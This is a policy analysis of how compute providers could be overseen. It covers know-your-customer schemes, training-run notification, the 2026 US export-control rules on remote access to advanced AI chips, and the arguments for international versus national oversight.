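Compute providers can enforce rules by withholding their machines. They can already close an account, but Heim and colleagues also describe a less drastic method, in which the provider refuses to start a large job until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Under the EU's two-week deadline, a very large cluster could finish a training run before the developer has to notify the Commission. Requiring proof of notice before the run starts would fix this weakness.

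Proponents of international agreement keep verification and enforcement separate. A provider that finds a discrepancy might only ask the customer to explain it, and a government might order a provider to cut off a customer based on intelligence the provider has never seen.

This gives a lot of responsibility to companies with their own interests. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that when a developer and its provider are the same firm, or close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Their suggestions include spot checks on providers, a whistleblower scheme, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and perhaps licences for providers. Independence would be hard to arrange at a company such as Meta, which mainly supplies its own teams, so an outside inspector would probably have to do much of the checking.

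Other proposals would give providers less discretion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body require providers to log all access and refuse compute above a threshold to anyone they have not verified. It also suggests that chips could report large-scale use automatically. Heim and colleagues are more cautious about how much information leaves the provider. Under one of their options, the provider would contact the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

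### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

Egan and Heim had already worked out one part of this system in more detail. They wrote for the US government and modelled it on banks' identity checks.

The scheme would apply to customers above a threshold measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the most advanced models. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, and expected the threshold to cover only a handful of models. They wanted the government to review it regularly. By their account, training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest runs of December 2026 would be between 9 and 80 times as large as those of October 2023, and an unchanged threshold would cover far more than the frontier. More efficient algorithms could also reduce the compute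 needed to train a model of the same ability, so the government might have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models.

A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If it had not finished its checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would end the customer's access. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the 90-day run on 38,000 H100s would set off the warnings on about day 45 and day 72. On a million H100s, the second warning would come only about 16 hours before the threshold. Egan and Heim do not expect providers to depend on these warnings often. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order before the work starts.

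A threshold based on a customer's total compute use would catch some customers whose largest training run was well below it. Egan and Heim note that developing a model could take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, and Denain and Wu's more recent spending estimates suggest a larger gap. These false alarms are tolerable in an identity check, where they mean some extra forms, but they would be more serious if a government treated the total as evidence of a single large run.

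To check a customer, the provider would collect its registration documents and the names of its directors. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and record their dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would look into anyone the customer was subletting it to.

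Most customers would then go no further than the provider's files. The provider would report a customer to the government if it matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations
- owners, board members or managers with strong links to a "country of concern"
- internet addresses in such a country, or large flows of data to or from it
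- unclear sources of money
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for leading models

Under this scheme, the American provider would have to identify the Canadian developer but would probably not report it to Washington unless the request was unusually large. Nearly all the warning signs concern who the customer is and where its connections lie, and only the last concerns the size of the job. This matters for an international version because "country of concern" is an American category. Malaysia might agree to have providers report very large jobs but not to treat Chinese ownership as suspicious in itself. An agreement based only on the size of the job would be easier for countries to agree on, but it would leave out much of what made the scheme attractive to the United States.

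Egan and Heim propose bringing in partners gradually. They would begin with diplomacy, especially with countries that have many data centres, and adapt the argument to each one. For the EU, they would emphasise that the checks add little to the cost of complying with the AI Act. For Japan, they think national security would be more persuasive than public safety. Because the British government was wary of burdening innovation, they suggest asking Microsoft, which had proposed know-your-customer checks for AI, to help make the case there. In the longer term, they want an intergovernmental organisation similar to the one that sets standards against money laundering. They would keep the threat of withholding American chips in reserve.

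They set out the positions of five partners: the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada and Australia. In the running example, an agreement among these partners and the United States would include the developer's and the provider's governments, but not Malaysia's.

### Why one country might not be enough

American policy has changed a good deal since these proposals. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110 as their case study, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Egan and Heim, writing shortly before Executive Order 14110 appeared, proposed using a 2021 order from Trump's first term that told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who was opening accounts. If that authority proved too narrow, they proposed asking for a new order. Neither scheme logically depends on Executive Order 14110, but the next steps Heim and colleagues proposed built on record-keeping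 that the government had already begun to set up. An ally that had designed its own reports to match the American ones would have lost its counterpart when Trump revoked the order.

Heim and colleagues' main argument for multilateral adoption is that a scheme in one country would push some of the activity it was meant to reveal into other countries. Large providers already have data centres across the world, and customers can use them remotely. Providers in the country with the scheme would lose business, and its government would see less. Heim and colleagues expect malicious customers and high-risk projects to be among those that leave.

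Heim and colleagues also think that legal conflicts like those over cross-border data would probably follow if the United States alone ordered American providers to report their foreign customers. The country where a global provider has its headquarters can require it to disclose data that the country where the data is stored forbids it to disclose. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to obtain data that American companies were storing abroad. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy.

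Governments could also use an oversight scheme for spying. Details of a rival country's AI development could be valuable, and governments have shown that they will use companies to obtain information. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services on request, and an American surveillance order that gave the US government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. Customers who expect spying will avoid providers in countries with an oversight scheme. An international agreement would therefore have to require providers to report and also limit what governments can collect and how they can use it.

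For close allies, they suggest that a provider report to the government of the customer's home country, as long as that government exchanges some information with the US government. In the example, the American provider would report to the Canadian government, which could then check the developer's own figures. The US government would receive whatever the two countries had agreed to share. The Malaysian government would receive no information unless it also joined the arrangement.

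Heim and colleagues think that privacy law is less of an obstacle for frontier AI than for cloud services in general, because the EU's data protection rules mainly cover people and frontier AI customers are companies. This reasoning applies to chip-hours and billing totals, but the home addresses and dates of birth on Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements are personal data however large the company is. Governments would have to negotiate protection for these details or leave them out of the reports.

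Some states may not want to join an international agreement. Heim and colleagues mention that Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes, and that countries sceptical of AI risks might do the same with light regulation. India, Japan and the UK were exploring ways to build more of their own computing capacity, which could make them less interested in a common approach.

The case for multilateral adoption is plausible but not well tested. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the international side in detail, especially the law. The papers also come from overlapping groups of researchers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lennart Heim co-wrote Dennis and colleagues' ranking, the know-your-customer proposal, and the paper on the four provider roles.

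### A duty that states may already have

International law may already give states a reason to regulate compute providers. Under the principle of due diligence, a state should take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its control from causing serious harm in other states. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) argues that, where this duty applies, a state could meet it by regulating these providers.

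Luo is concerned with "grey-zone" operations, such as influence campaigns, cyber operations and autonomous surveillance. Each may be too minor to count as a use of force or a prohibited intervention, but together they can limit what another state can do. National liability law usually responds after the damage, and international law often has little effect until someone can attribute a serious act to a state. A compute provider can act earlier because it can identify customers, keep records and restrict access.

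The proposed duties would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what is known about the risk, how much control there is over the infrastructure, what means are available, and how much leverage the provider has over the customer. A government might require providers to identify customers, preserve records, report certain high-risk activity or suspend a particular customer's access. In Luo's account, the due-diligence duty under international law belongs to the state, and companies' obligations would come from that state's legislation. Luo calls the central claim modest and does not argue that private companies owe a general due-diligence duty under international law.

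Relying on a duty that states arguably already have appeals to supporters of international oversight because states would not have to negotiate the basic obligation from scratch. Canada, Malaysia and the United States could each begin to regulate providers on that basis. But this would not create a common threshold or a common form, or settle who receives the reports. The states would also struggle to decide how much each should do, since Malaysia controls the site and the United States has authority over the provider's parent company.

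Another difficulty is that, if a state's duty grows with what it knows, a government that never asks who is using its data centres could claim to owe very little. The argument is much stronger if due diligence includes a duty to find out, which would make customer checks part of the minimum. It offers less support for notification of large training runs, because someone can run an influence campaign with a small or openly available model. The most helpful records would show who used the machines to carry out the campaign.

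### The cost of agreeing

One objection is that international agreements take a long time to reach, while AI changes quickly. Dennis and colleagues accept much of this, describing international cooperation as complex and costly and saying that not all AI issues require it. Their ranking is a way of choosing the issues where the effort is worthwhile.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the drawbacks in more detail. Countries give up some sovereignty, have less room to experiment or adapt rules to local conditions, and may spend a long time negotiating with governments that have different priorities. The loss of experimentation is a concern here. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and South Korea's, and the Commission is already reviewing it. If governments had agreed on one number in 2023, they might now be negotiating to change it.

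Supporters of an agreement can answer that countries need to count compute and identify customers in the same way, but do not need the same threshold. A provider's statement that a customer used 5×10^25 FLOP would be useful to a government whatever its threshold, and each government could change its threshold without reopening the agreement. But allowing different thresholds would reduce the protection against arbitrage, since a developer could still look for the country with the highest one.

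Views also differ on what kind of cooperation could keep up with the technology. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, oppose consolidating global governance and argue that only networked and distributed cooperation can respond to the pace of AI development. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) adds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate efforts to make national rules and technical standards compatible. These arguments are strong against waiting for a new world organisation, but weaker against an agreement between a few regulators to exchange reports on very large customers, because that would itself be a form of networked cooperation.

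The direct cost to companies might be fairly low. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, but they expect a compute scheme to affect only a small number of large providers and customers. The scheme would stay that narrow only if governments kept the threshold high enough to exclude everyone else.

How hard an agreement is to negotiate depends more on which countries have to take part. According to a count reported by ITPro, the United States, China and the EU together have 75 of the 132 public cloud regions with AI chips, or about 57%. An agreement between only the United States and the EU would be easier to reach, but it would cover just 40% of these regions. The count gives every region equal weight, whatever its size, and excludes clusters that developers own themselves.

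## The view that the country supplying the chips should set the rules

On another view, governments do not need to negotiate, because the United States already controls the supply of chips that nearly every large data centre needs. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the factories that make them, mostly in Taiwan, use American software and equipment. The United States claims authority under its export law over these chips wherever they are. It can therefore attach conditions to their use in Malaysia or Brazil without an agreement with either country, and it can enforce those conditions by holding up the next shipment.

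US export law distinguishes three kinds of transaction. An export sends a chip out of the United States, and a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. A "transfer (in-country)" changes who has the chip, or what they use it for, within one foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends these rules to some goods made abroad with American technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that rule still applies to advanced chips worldwide. Whenever a transaction needs a licence, the US government can ask questions before granting one.

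This approach is attractive largely because it is fast. The newest of these rules took effect on 19 November 2026, four days after the government announced it. The public can still comment, but companies have to comply in the meantime, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Foreign data centres also have a strong reason to answer the US government's questions, since they may not get chips otherwise.

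Some supporters of international rules accept part of this argument. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) told the US Commerce Department that a domestic scheme could work in the short term because the United States has a large share of the cloud market and influence over chip supply. They still thought cooperation would be vital in the longer term.

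### The rules before November 2026

Executive Order 14110 called for a rule, proposed in January 2024, that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report the ones that trained large AI models. Heim and Egan write that the order meant these reports to catch models that could help with malicious cyber activity, with the 10^26 threshold as a starting definition. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would also have had to identify their customers. The proposal is the only measure described here under which a compute provider would have told the government about a training run.

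The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version. When President Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction behind the training-run reports. The customer checks also rested on the 2021 order from his first term, so the department could in principle revive that half of the proposal. Since the revocation, however, the government has mostly relied on conditions on the chips themselves.

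The most ambitious attempt came five days before Trump returned to office, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the "AI Diffusion Rule". Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that companies would have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world or to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the rule capped the number of chips most countries could receive, exempted a group of allies, and created a separate licensing track for data centres that met strict security conditions.

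Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month the bureau announced that it would not enforce it, a decision Morrison Foerster links to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The rule remained in law, unenforced, until the bureau formally withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal also removed the control on model weights, a provision of export law that depended on the amount of training compute. Because no treaty required the US government to keep the rule, it could abandon enforcement on its own, and it did so four months after issuing the rule.

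The next step loosened one control while adding customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, concerns sales to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials had normally refused such sales. They now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, several of which concern people who would use the chips remotely:

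- The buyer must check its customers, to keep military users and companies on US blacklists from logging in.
- The exporter must give the bureau a description of those checks, and a list of intended remote users in, or owned from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on them to a user missing from the application, unless the bureau agrees.

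The condition about weights is unusual because it covers the finished model as well as the machines. But all these checks apply only to exporters who want this route to a licence, and the bureau expected about 100 extra applications a year. The January rule also kept the normal policy of refusing licences when Chinese companies wanted to buy such chips for sites outside China. It did not settle whether they could rent the chips there. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), these companies had been able to do so, including in Southeast Asia.

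### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) directly addresses renting chips. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments and may still change it. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order that replaced the older term.

Under the main licence requirement, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". "Knowledge" includes awareness that such access is highly probable. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A commentary in National Law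 Review (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Officials decide applications case by case.

TPP stands for total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's speed:

**TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate × bit length of the operation**

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The rate is in trillions per second. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but those numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of a group of chips.

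According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, each holding 72 chips, would also be enough. The Canadian developer's cluster of 38,000 H100s has a TPP of about 602 million, some 50 times the threshold. Because TPP measures capacity regardless of how long the chips are used, a developer could use 700 H100s for three years without exceeding the threshold, but would exceed it by using 800 for a week.

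The count covers the access that restricted companies receive, not the size of the data centre. It includes access across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one facility. A restricted company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by renting 500 H100s at each of two linked sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks it is unclear whether the operator must combine the access it gives separate restricted customers. If it must, two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each would take the data centre over the threshold, though neither would alone.

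The rule also applies to computing provided "for" a restricted company. The bureau says this includes renting to an unrestricted customer that is training, or helping to train, a model for a restricted company, or that provides models to one. The Canadian developer has no Chinese owners, but its 90-day rental in Malaysia could require a licence if it agreed to supply its finished model to a Chinese company.

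To find all this out, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier has the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An operator that has promised its customers confidentiality may have to renegotiate their contracts. Even where no licence is necessary, Jones Day adds, the supplier must warn the recipient that it will need one if it later starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold.

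That warning matters because the duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully imports chips and, a year later, signs a large Chinese tenant. Although the chips have not moved or changed owner, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, for which the operator needs a licence. Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement, because the usual allowance for products with only a small share of American parts does not apply if the company knows about the prohibited use.

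Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing have 90 days to get a licence to continue or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that the operator must have the licence by then, not merely have applied for it. The provision does not define "significant volume", though the bureau presumably meant the 12 million figure.

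The licence requirement for restricted customers has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on a social network, if the supplier reports the arrangement. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the system must do nothing else and cannot generate new content. A Chinese retailer could therefore use rented chips to rank its products, but could not also use them to train a chatbot.

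Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to prohibited users. The government can add countries to the list. Officials will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

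Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier sends the bureau detailed monthly reports on the products. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so an American company operating in Malaysia still needs a licence to serve a large Chinese customer.

Applied to new shipments of H100s to a data centre in Malaysia, the two requirements work roughly as follows.

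| Who operates the data centre | Who uses the chips | Licence because the chips go to Malaysia? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | Canadian developer, 38,000 chips | No, but monthly reports | No |
| Malaysian company | Canadian developer, 38,000 chips | Yes | No |
| American company | Canadian subsidiary of a Chinese company, 38,000 chips | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
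| American company | Canadian developer supplying its model to a Chinese company, 38,000 chips | No, but monthly reports | Probably, if the supplier knows |
| American company | Chinese retailer, 5,000 chips, only for product recommendations | No, but monthly reports | No, if the supplier reports it |

### Nationality instead of safety

In the table, the licence requirement depends on where companies have their headquarters and whom they serve, not on whether a developer tests its models or keeps the weights secure. The rule does not require the Canadian developer or its American provider to give notice of a training run, however large. But it would require a licence if a Chinese drug company trained a model to read X-rays on 800 H100s in Singapore.

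This follows from the bureau's purpose, which is to keep certain foreign companies from using American technology to develop weapons, spy or carry out cyberattacks. AI safety regulators worry about some of the same dangers, but the bureau deals with them by restricting who gets the computing power. A European or American developer could build a model with the same dangerous abilities without triggering the rule.

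The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States. According to National Law Review, chips in an American building have not been exported, so computing rented from there falls outside the text. A Chinese company's rental of machines in Malaysia now requires a licence, while the same rental in Virginia does not. The January 2024 proposal would have covered some of this gap, because a Chinese company that rented machines in Virginia for a run above 10^26 operations could have appeared in a report to the Commerce Department.

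Supporters of acting alone could reply that the chain of questions from chip supplier to data centre to customer could later include questions about safety. The bureau could require notice of large training runs as a condition of a licence, much as it already attaches conditions about model weights to some sales to China. That seems feasible for transactions that need a licence, but an ordinary customer of an American company in Malaysia does not trigger that requirement, and a very large run might take place under this kind of arrangement. The information would also go to Washington, and Canada or Malaysia would have no right to it.

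### Does the bureau have the power?

For years the US government advised that renting out computing power was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014. The bureau reasoned, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The customer sends data and receives results, while the chip stays where it is.

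The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind these rules, to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through the cloud. Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026. It had not become law by 18 November. WilmerHale infers that the bureau thought it needed new legislation, and doubts whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

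The best reply is that the rule mostly regulates chips. The 2018 Act lets the bureau control exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and the bureau has long required licences based on how a buyer will use a product. Barring a supplier from shipping servers to a data centre that will serve a Chinese military contractor looks like an ordinary use of that power.

The duty is harder to defend when an operator already has the chips and merely takes on a new customer, because the bureau has to call this a transfer even though nothing has moved. The 90-day provision looks weaker still because, as WilmerHale notes, the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. If both parts failed, the bureau would still have considerable leverage, since data centres need new chips every few years and it could refuse them to an operator that had ignored it.

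The government may not have been united, either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. If they did, the rule might be short-lived, as the AI Diffusion Rule was, but this is speculation based on a single phrase.

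### Was renting already illegal?

Since October 2023, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. The bureau now also maintains that this requirement has always covered some renting. In its reading, chips are "for" a Chinese company if the company was directly or indirectly behind the purchase, or if it remotely uses more than half of the data centre's total computing power. The bureau advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

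This reading has some merit. If a data centre in Malaysia orders 5,000 chips because one Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them, it is natural enough to say the chips are for that company. The older and new requirements also apply to different customers. A Chinese company renting 500 of a data centre's 600 H100s uses 83% of its computing power but only about 7.9 million TPP, so it falls under the older requirement alone. A company renting 1,000 of 38,000 H100s uses less than 3% but exceeds the new threshold.

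The history still weakens the bureau's case. When it issued the October 2023 rule, it asked the public how it should address access to AI chips through cloud companies. Heim and Egan answered that December. They assumed that existing controls did not stop Chinese companies from using the chips this way, and they saw this as a gap for the government to address. An agency would not normally ask how to address something it had just prohibited, although the bureau might have been asking only about smaller customers.

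Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 advice must now decide whether to disclose conduct they reasonably thought was legal. This makes it harder for other governments to plan around the American system, because they cannot be sure that published advice describes what the rules mean.

### The burden on other countries

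Data centre operators outside the United States will do much of the checking. An operator in Norway or Japan that uses American chips must be able to show who owns its customers and, in some cases, whom those customers serve. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect existing customer relationships even in allied countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and sees technical difficulties in deciding which sites count as linked.

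Local companies in the five named countries, such as Malaysia, now need American permission for each supply of advanced chips, while American competitors operating there do not. The bureau also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", which could face consequences including import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower status in the export-control system, and blacklisting of the companies involved. Holland & Knight expect another part of the rule to cause immediate disruption for chip designers in countries outside a group of US partners, notably Israel, unless the designers already have approved status.

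Malaysia plans to impose a disclosure duty and has asked for a list of Nvidia's buyers, which suggests that pressure can work up to a point. Its government is trying to cooperate, but it needs information that the United States collects but does not automatically share.

Defenders of the rule can fairly say that it bans neither chips nor customers outright. Licences are available, most data centres in allied countries presumably have few large Chinese tenants, and an operator with good customer records may find the checks manageable. The rule would also be less burdensome than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped most countries' supply. The earlier rule, however, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 advanced chips, without a licence. The new limit is less than half that, although it counts access by restricted companies rather than shipments.

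### The incentive to do without American chips

Export controls of this kind weaken as other countries become less dependent on the supplier. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that completely cutting Chinese customers off from rented computing could reduce America's share of the cloud market, push China to develop its own technology, and send demand to less regulated countries. They preferred to restrict only companies already on the Entity List, and only above a high threshold. They would monitor smaller customers for signs of trouble, for example by collecting figures every six months on how much computing American providers sold to each region.

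The November rule is much broader. It covers every company from the listed countries and starts at 758 H100s, which would take about twelve years to perform 10^26 operations at the utilisation assumed earlier. The bureau might answer that it is also concerned with running models, and that a few hundred chips can run a capable model for many users. Heim and Egan argued against a general restriction "at this stage", when models had not yet shown serious national-security risks, but pointed out that a government could impose one quickly if that changed.

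The bureau has tried to limit the alternatives. The same rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own advanced chip and have a foreign factory make it, because such factories also depend on American technology. A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent American chips abroad would then have to rely on chips made in China. This may slow its work for some years, but it also gives Chinese manufacturers a more certain market. When a customer switches to them, American suppliers can no longer ask about its computing.

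The two rules of 2026 are hard to reconcile on this point. Since January, US officials have been willing to consider sales of H200s to buyers in China, where the United States cannot take the chips back. But a data centre in Singapore has needed a licence since November to rent similar chips to the same buyers, even though the data centre could switch the chips off at any time.

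## The view that oversight should stay with each country

Data centres in Malaysia now have to follow a US chip rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told operators to comply on 18 November 2026, although he still wanted US officials to explain the licensing and what it meant for services to third parties. A treaty might give a country like Malaysia more say. Alternatively, each country could oversee only the machines on its own territory.

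People who want oversight to stay with each country have different reasons. Some want their own law to apply, some do not trust foreign governments with the reports, and some think the checks cost too much. The current US administration objects to global AI governance in principle. These reasons do not all support the same policy, and the objection about cost also applies to national rules.

### Whose law applies to the machines

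Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that territorial jurisdiction is the most enforceable kind and that every state, large or small, has it. A government can send an inspector to a building on its own territory without asking another country. Its law is difficult to enforce on a building abroad, and other states may contest the attempt.

Hosting data centres gives some countries influence over AI that they would otherwise lack. The United States has authority over leading developers, and the EU has a market that developers want to sell in. Malaysia has neither, but it has data centres. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that a country with chips suited to training could require audits of developers' algorithms and data before a run begins.

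Under a common regime, countries would negotiate over this power, and the larger ones would probably gain the most. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which the United States and its allies would sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the oversight scheme. They warn that this carries significant risks. A host country that joined on those terms would have formally consented, but it would be applying rules it had little chance to refuse.

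China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, made a similar complaint at the Security Council on 23 September 2026, accusing "certain major Powers" of trying to keep a monopoly on the technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The White House, by contrast, does not want to give authority to international bodies whose standards Russia and China could shape, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

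The two governments have much the same fear of domination by one power but draw opposite conclusions from it. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The fear is about who writes the rules, so it supports separate national regimes only if smaller countries could not get a fair hearing in any shared one.

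### What a report would give away

A report that a customer has reserved 38,000 chips for 90 days would be useful to a competitor, even though it contains no code or data. It would show roughly how much the customer was spending on its next model and when training might finish. Such reports on every large customer in a country could together show how quickly the country's AI industry was growing, and perhaps something about its armed forces.

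Two laws are the standard examples of how a foreign government might obtain this information. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires an American provider that receives a valid legal demand to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. European officials have persistently objected to the Act, according to *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the US president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges companies to help the intelligence services, may also have effects outside China, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

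Both laws already apply without any shared regime, so they are a weaker argument for keeping oversight national. In the running example, US investigators with a warrant could demand the American provider's logs whether or not Malaysia had joined an agreement. If the developer had rented from a Chinese company, the Chinese government might be able to demand that company's logs. Malaysia cannot guarantee that a provider's records stay private, even if it keeps its own regulator's files private.

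A shared regime would still be a change, because foreign officials could regularly receive figures on every large customer without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing or obtaining a warrant. People could reasonably find that more intrusive than an occasional legal demand.

Heim and colleagues suggest using confidential computing to protect some of what developers want to hide. Features built into the chips would stop the provider from reading a customer's code and data, so the provider could not pass them to a government. But the provider would still know how many chips the customer had rented and for how long, which is what a report would contain.

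Customers might also hope that providers would stay neutral. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies become a "Digital Switzerland" that would side with no government in a cyberattack. In 2022 it helped defend Ukrainian government networks against Russia. Heim and colleagues take this as a sign that voluntary neutrality has limits, even if the cause was good.

Secrecy can also be a problem within a single country. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said Malaysia should first set up a secure, confidential way for operators to report, so that officials could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information. NSTAC also heard that people living under authoritarian governments might avoid American cloud services if they had to identify themselves, for fear that their own security services would find out. A rule that kept records in the customer's own country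 would be worse for these people than one that sent them abroad.

### The cost of checking every foreign customer

The most detailed criticism of customer checks comes from NSTAC, which considered those in the 2021 order from Trump's first term. The checks were meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American machines to attack American targets. The committee concluded that they were unlikely to reduce this abuse and could cause friction with allies.

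It mainly argued that the most dangerous customers would be the best at passing the checks. Hackers working for a foreign state can use American internet addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses, or break into someone else's account. Demand for convincing false identities would grow, and providers would hold more personal data for thieves to steal. Some attackers would move to uncooperative providers abroad, and others would buy through foreign resellers, which the proposed checks did not clearly address.

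Honest customers might leave too. The committee heard that Europeans could see the checks as a new American surveillance programme, and that Alibaba and Huawei might gain most, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection. One participant said identity checks required by another government had seriously hurt its business in that country because customers did not want to give the extra information. Small and medium-sized providers would also find the record-keeping harder to afford.

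Much of this evidence is opinion. Some US officials told the committee that the checks would make threats easier to monitor, while another said there was no data on whether they would be useful. The committee could not find a study comparing cloud companies with banks, which already check their customers. Its members also had interests at stake. Stephen Schmidt, an Amazon executive, co-chaired the subcommittee on the subject with Hock Tan of the chip company Broadcom, according to a meeting summary (NSTAC, 2023). Amazon would have had to carry out the checks. This is a good reason to want independent evidence, though it does not make the criticism wrong.

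The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left some room for a cheaper approach. It invited alternatives to the identity checks, including a "consortium" of providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*.

The criticism is much weaker against a rule limited to very large training runs. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the committee's objections to identifying every foreign customer, but reply that their scheme would involve only a few companies. A hacker can open a small account in minutes with a stolen identity, but a customer who wants 38,000 chips would find that much harder. That customer could still use a front company, though, or use Alibaba instead.

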